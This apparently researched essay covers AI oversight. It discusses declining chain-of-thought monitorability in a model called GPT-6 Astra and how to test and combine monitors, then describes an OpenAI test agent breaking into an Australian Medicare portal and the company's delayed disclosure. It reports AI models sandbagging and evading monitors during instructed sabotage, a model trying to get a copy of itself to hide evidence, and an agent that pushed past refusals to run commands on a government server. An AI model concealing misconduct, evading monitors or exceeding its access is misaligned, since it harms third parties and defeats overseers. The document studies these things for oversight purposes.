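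### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of readable reasoning

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misconduct from it. It seemed secure in March 2026, when The Decoder reported that reasoning models almost universally failed to control what appeared in their chain of thought when researchers asked them to. A model without that control can't easily disguise its reasoning, and OpenAI reportedly found the result encouraging.

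Evidence from six months later was less reassuring. Forkast, a trade site, puts the score for chain-of-thought control at 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller safety document, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had already put their names to a mid-2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

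When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes get past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had asked for. These results show what Astra can do under instruction. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. The company found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because the model then writes down less that could give it away.

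OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its staff give to agents, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol did. This could mean that Astra behaves better, or that the monitor missed more of its misconduct. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's misconduct but only 45 per cent of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often.

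METR (2026) had raised this possibility in June, writing in its evaluation of Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thought this especially plausible because OpenAI had reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't settle the question, because doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

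To explain the whole difference in flags, the monitor would have to miss far more of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI also found that Astra took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, where a tester can look at what the model did. Much of the improvement is probably real, but a principal can't tell how much from the number of flags alone, because that number would fall whether his agents were improving or his monitor was getting worse.

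OpenAI responded by extending misalignment monitoring to every customer run in which Astra uses tools, which it says takes significant compute. It accepts that it needs methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. One option is to look for patterns in the model's internal calculations. Goodfire sells small classifiers that do this, and according to Inc. Russia they rely on signals that are harder to fake than outward behaviour. eWeek reports that OpenAI's new system includes classifiers of this type.

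Monitors could still detect some problems if they lost part of the agent's reasoning, and the loss might occasionally help. Anthropic's monitor, for example, flagged far more of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it did not have access to the model's reasoning. A firm could reasonably run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that reads only instructions, commands and results. The monitor with the reasoning would be more likely to catch a plan before the agent carried it out, while the other would be harder for the agent to persuade.

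### Another writer of dispatches?

The monitor stands between the principal and the record, much as the junior official who first read each letter did at the Colonial Office. If a monitor gives a harmful run a score of 20, it has in effect filed the run away, and nobody will know about the harm unless something else draws attention to it. The July investigation showed how readily an AI analyst can accept an agent's excuses. According to Inc. Russia, Willison, the blogger who checked the Bun rewrite, also worries that a malicious model may suspect that another model is watching it and try to deceive the watcher.

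The monitor is a delegate, and the principal depends on what it selects from the logs. But developers can check a monitor in several ways that ministers could not check a governor, and the most useful is to test it on cases where they already know the answer. They can mix 100 transcripts with planted misconduct into the day's runs and count how many the monitor flags. The British government could not invent a border crisis in Natal to see how Frere reported it, and if it had, Frere would have remembered the test the next time. Developers can give the monitor the same case again with different wording, and it will have no memory of the earlier run.

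The same method can test the on-call staff. If the firm plants some of the alerts they receive, it will find out how often they recognise real misconduct, and they will have a reason to keep reading carefully after a hundred false alarms.

Developers can also run several monitors on one transcript. Suppose the invented firm has two, each as accurate as the original, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an alert from either is enough, they catch 99 per cent of the harmful runs but send about 2,000 false alerts a day. If both have to agree, they catch 81 per cent and send about one false alert a day. The firm could use the first rule for runs that can touch customer data or the internet, where a miss would do more harm, and the second for everything else.

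Two monitors will usually make related mistakes, however. Two copies of one model will tend to accept the same excuses, and even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. A harmless security test will look suspicious to almost any monitor. In the worst case, the second monitor makes the same mistakes as the first and adds only cost. The firm can measure the overlap by checking whether both miss the same planted cases. It can then try to reduce it by using different models or giving them different parts of the record, as with the monitor that never sees the reasoning.

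Comparing the monitor to a governor is slightly misleading, because a governor reported on his own conduct, while the monitor reads the original record of another agent's. The monitor is more like the East India Company's examiners, who summarised other people's decisions. Someone who doubts an alert can open the transcript at the marked line. But nothing prompts anyone to look at the runs that produce no alert, so the firm also needs people to read a random sample of those.

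A principal should consider the limits of testing before he relies on a monitor alone. A monitor that catches all 100 planted cases could still plausibly miss as many as 3 per cent of such cases. More importantly, the result applies only to misconduct like the planted cases. Before May 2026 a tester at OpenAI would probably have planted stolen files and false reports, but would have been unlikely to think of agents leaving one another notes in a package store. After the attack, OpenAI improved its searches for that sort of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight".

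Willison prefers detailed logs of network traffic and conventional tools to AI monitors, and thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their networks too loosely. Avery Pennarun, the head of the networking company Tailscale, likewise told Inc. Russia that firms should control agents by the same principles as any other network user. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a sealed test contacts the internet doesn't depend on judging the agent's intent, and the agent's arguments can't affect it. The rule would miss the deleted invoices, which never left the server, but it would have suited the tests at both companies, where staff believed there were no outside connections.

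## The Australian Medicare breach: a government without the logs

Better monitoring tells a company more about its own agents, but outsiders harmed by those agents still know only what the company reports. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it almost 12 weeks later from an email. OpenAI was the agent's principal in the usual sense, because it had set the agent's task. But Australian ministers were responsible for the website and had to answer for it in parliament. They wanted to question OpenAI, but they depended largely on the company for the facts.

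### From the break-in to the prime minister

In an internal OpenAI test, the agent had to find information about public spending on medicines. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, ran the portal on an old system.

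After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

Accounts date the break-in to either 18 or 19 June because it happened between four and five in the morning on the 19th in eastern Australia, when it was still the 18th in the United States. The dates below are Australian.

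| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in | Days since OpenAI's internal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | by 12 August | 54 | 0 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 | 29 |
| Staff at Services Australia see the email | 11 September | 84 | 30 |
| News reaches the prime minister's office | about 19 September | 92 | 38 |
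| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 | 43 |

OpenAI may have known about the break-in slightly before 12 August, so it took at most 54 days to find it and then at least 29 days to tell the government.

### How OpenAI found the break-in

Nothing seems to have alerted OpenAI in June. It found the break-in by searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face, in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. OpenAI had a clear reason to search by 20 July, when it realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, 31 of the 54 days had passed, and the remaining 23 were not a long time to find one run among billions.

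This was a success for logging. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so without OpenAI's stored records it might never have come to light. OpenAI has also been reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and may find more.

### What Services Australia had recorded

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. The government has kept the investigators' findings secret and does not appear to have said what the portal's own logs contained. A web server commonly records the time of each request and the network address it came from, so the agent may well have left traces there, and the test file was another possible clue. But somebody would have had to look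 for this evidence on an old portal full of statistics that nobody considered sensitive.

Even with OpenAI's description, Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness existed, and it needed its penetration testers, who look for holes by attacking a system with its owner's permission. The portal's logs evidently were not enough to confirm it quickly. At best, they could have shown what the agent did to that one server, but not why it did it or which other sites it visited.

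### The 29 days before the email

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a company searching billions of runs will turn up false leads, and a government that receives too many will stop taking them seriously. But OpenAI later moved faster, telling the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours in late September or early October. Anthropic had taken three days after identifying its incidents to notify the organisations its models broke into.

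During the wait, Services Australia also could not deliberately repair the hole the agent had found, because it did not know about it. The hole let the agent run instructions on a government server without a password. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, 29 days was a long time to leave this one open. There is no public sign that anyone else used it.

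OpenAI's report took 29 days, longer than the 18 to 23 days that telegrams took to reach London in the autumn of 1878, but slightly less than the 36 or so days for a dispatch that Frere wrote that December. Frere's dispatch spent that time in transit, whereas OpenAI's email would have arrived almost at once, and the 29 days passed before anyone sent it. A faster channel or a fuller log would not have shortened the delay, because OpenAI already had both.

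Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach some three weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it when they met. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, was asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. He replied that people at OpenAI had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, but that this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI would in future notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened.

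The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day, but they did not see the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that Services Australia told the government's cyber security centre about the breach on 15 September. The news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office. In all, it took about 38 days to get there from OpenAI's security team, two days longer than Frere's dispatch took to reach London.

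### What the government received

The government first received a five-paragraph written account by email. OpenAI used AI to help write it, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The email's subject was a "security vulnerability", and in it OpenAI explained that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. This was accurate, but a tired analyst could have mistaken it for another tip about a flaw and missed that OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to get in.

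The email then listed the model's actions, including reading parts of internal program files and obtaining a list of files. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, deleted data or kept a way back in. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", and later said it was providing "technical information" to investigators. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether this material included the agent's transcript, extracts from it or only a longer description of its actions.

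The government could check parts of the account itself. Its specialists tested the hole and confirmed it. The government also had good reason to believe the statement about patient records, because the portal held totals, not individual files. It was much less able to check what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere. Albanese named three other bodies whose websites the agents might have visited, including the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and Marles said that those visits had turned out to be "entirely normal". But Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Chris Minns, the state's premier, said an OpenAI agent had got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. This may have been a later visit, or one that had at first looked harmless. OpenAI's transcripts would probably show which, but the public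 has only the statements.

### Who can search the log

Once somebody has found the Medicare run, the oversight bandwidth problem hardly applies to it. If its transcript was 100,000 tokens long, like those of the invented firm, one investigator could read it in five hours. If it was 20 times longer, a small team could still finish it in a week or two. Investigators could see each refusal, each command, each file returned and the agent's written reasons for carrying on. They could also check the transcript for gaps against the portal's logs, if those survive, much as METR and Redwood did with the message board.

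But the transcript is stored on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI decides which runs to search, what to search for and whom to tell. Full logging let OpenAI find out what its agent had done but gave the Australian government no information. It arguably widened the gap between what the two knew, since OpenAI could now reconstruct the morning of 19 June in detail while the government did not know that anything had happened.

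Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. When that article appeared on 7 September, OpenAI had held a record of the Medicare breach for at least 26 days.

Even a truthful answer from a company can be hard to use. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that his company had examined "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. He is probably right, but the committee had no means of running the search again, and Anthropic's July search had also seemed complete until the company found a break-in it had missed.

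There are good reasons not to give a government every transcript. The transcripts contain working methods for breaking into other people's systems, and METR and Redwood found that OpenAI treats its models' raw reasoning as intellectual property. Services Australia also couldn't have done much with billions of runs. A right to see only the transcripts of runs that touched the government's own systems would avoid most of these objections, but the government would still rely on the company to find those runs.

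### Deadlines, penalties and access

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from an official review of the case and accepted them all. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers also promised a regulator with the power to impose large penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties for companies that build the most advanced models, including rapidly notifying the government of incidents and allowing independent evaluation of their models. The government has not yet decided when the rules will start or which companies they will cover.

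OpenAI says it would support mandatory disclosure. Kwon told the hearing that a legal framework would set "clear expectations", since the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary reports. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company had already apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

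The European Union already has deadlines of this kind. According to Fortune, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. If Australia had set the same limits and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, or by 14 August if it was among the most severe, instead of 10 September. The breach might not have counted, because the agent took no personal data and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

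Even with a two-day deadline that runs from discovery, the government would have heard about the break-in 56 days after it happened, because it went undiscovered for the first 54. Such a deadline could also reward a company for not searching its transcripts, since it would then have nothing to report. Live monitoring deals with this better. Kwon said that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and credited the alarm for the 48-hour notice to New South Wales.

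The review asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Burke argued that nobody should be able to plead that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such a law, not reading the logs might count as a failure to take reasonable steps. But a company that fears prosecution also has a reason to word its reports carefully or send them late. The review therefore recommends exploring protections for companies that report promptly, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. Piper Alderman notes that the ministers' announcement did not mention such protections.

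None of the six duties, as announced, would give the government a right to read transcripts. An independent evaluator might discover that a model tends to push past refusals but still not learn that it had done this to Medicare in June. The police might have been able to demand records, but they told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

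Access would also require people who can use it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provides for skilled staff to test models and investigate incidents, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* in Information Age, which the society publishes. In September a junior minister hoped to introduce the bills before the end of the year, but the government now plans to introduce them in 2027.

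Australians have a smaller version of their government's problem, since they cannot read the full review of the breach. Albanese suggested that it was withheld for national security reasons. Marles said that the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with a break-in that went unnoticed for 12 weeks, and the public cannot check what he meant. The emails that show how long the news took to move around Canberra were released on 23 November, after Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked for them.
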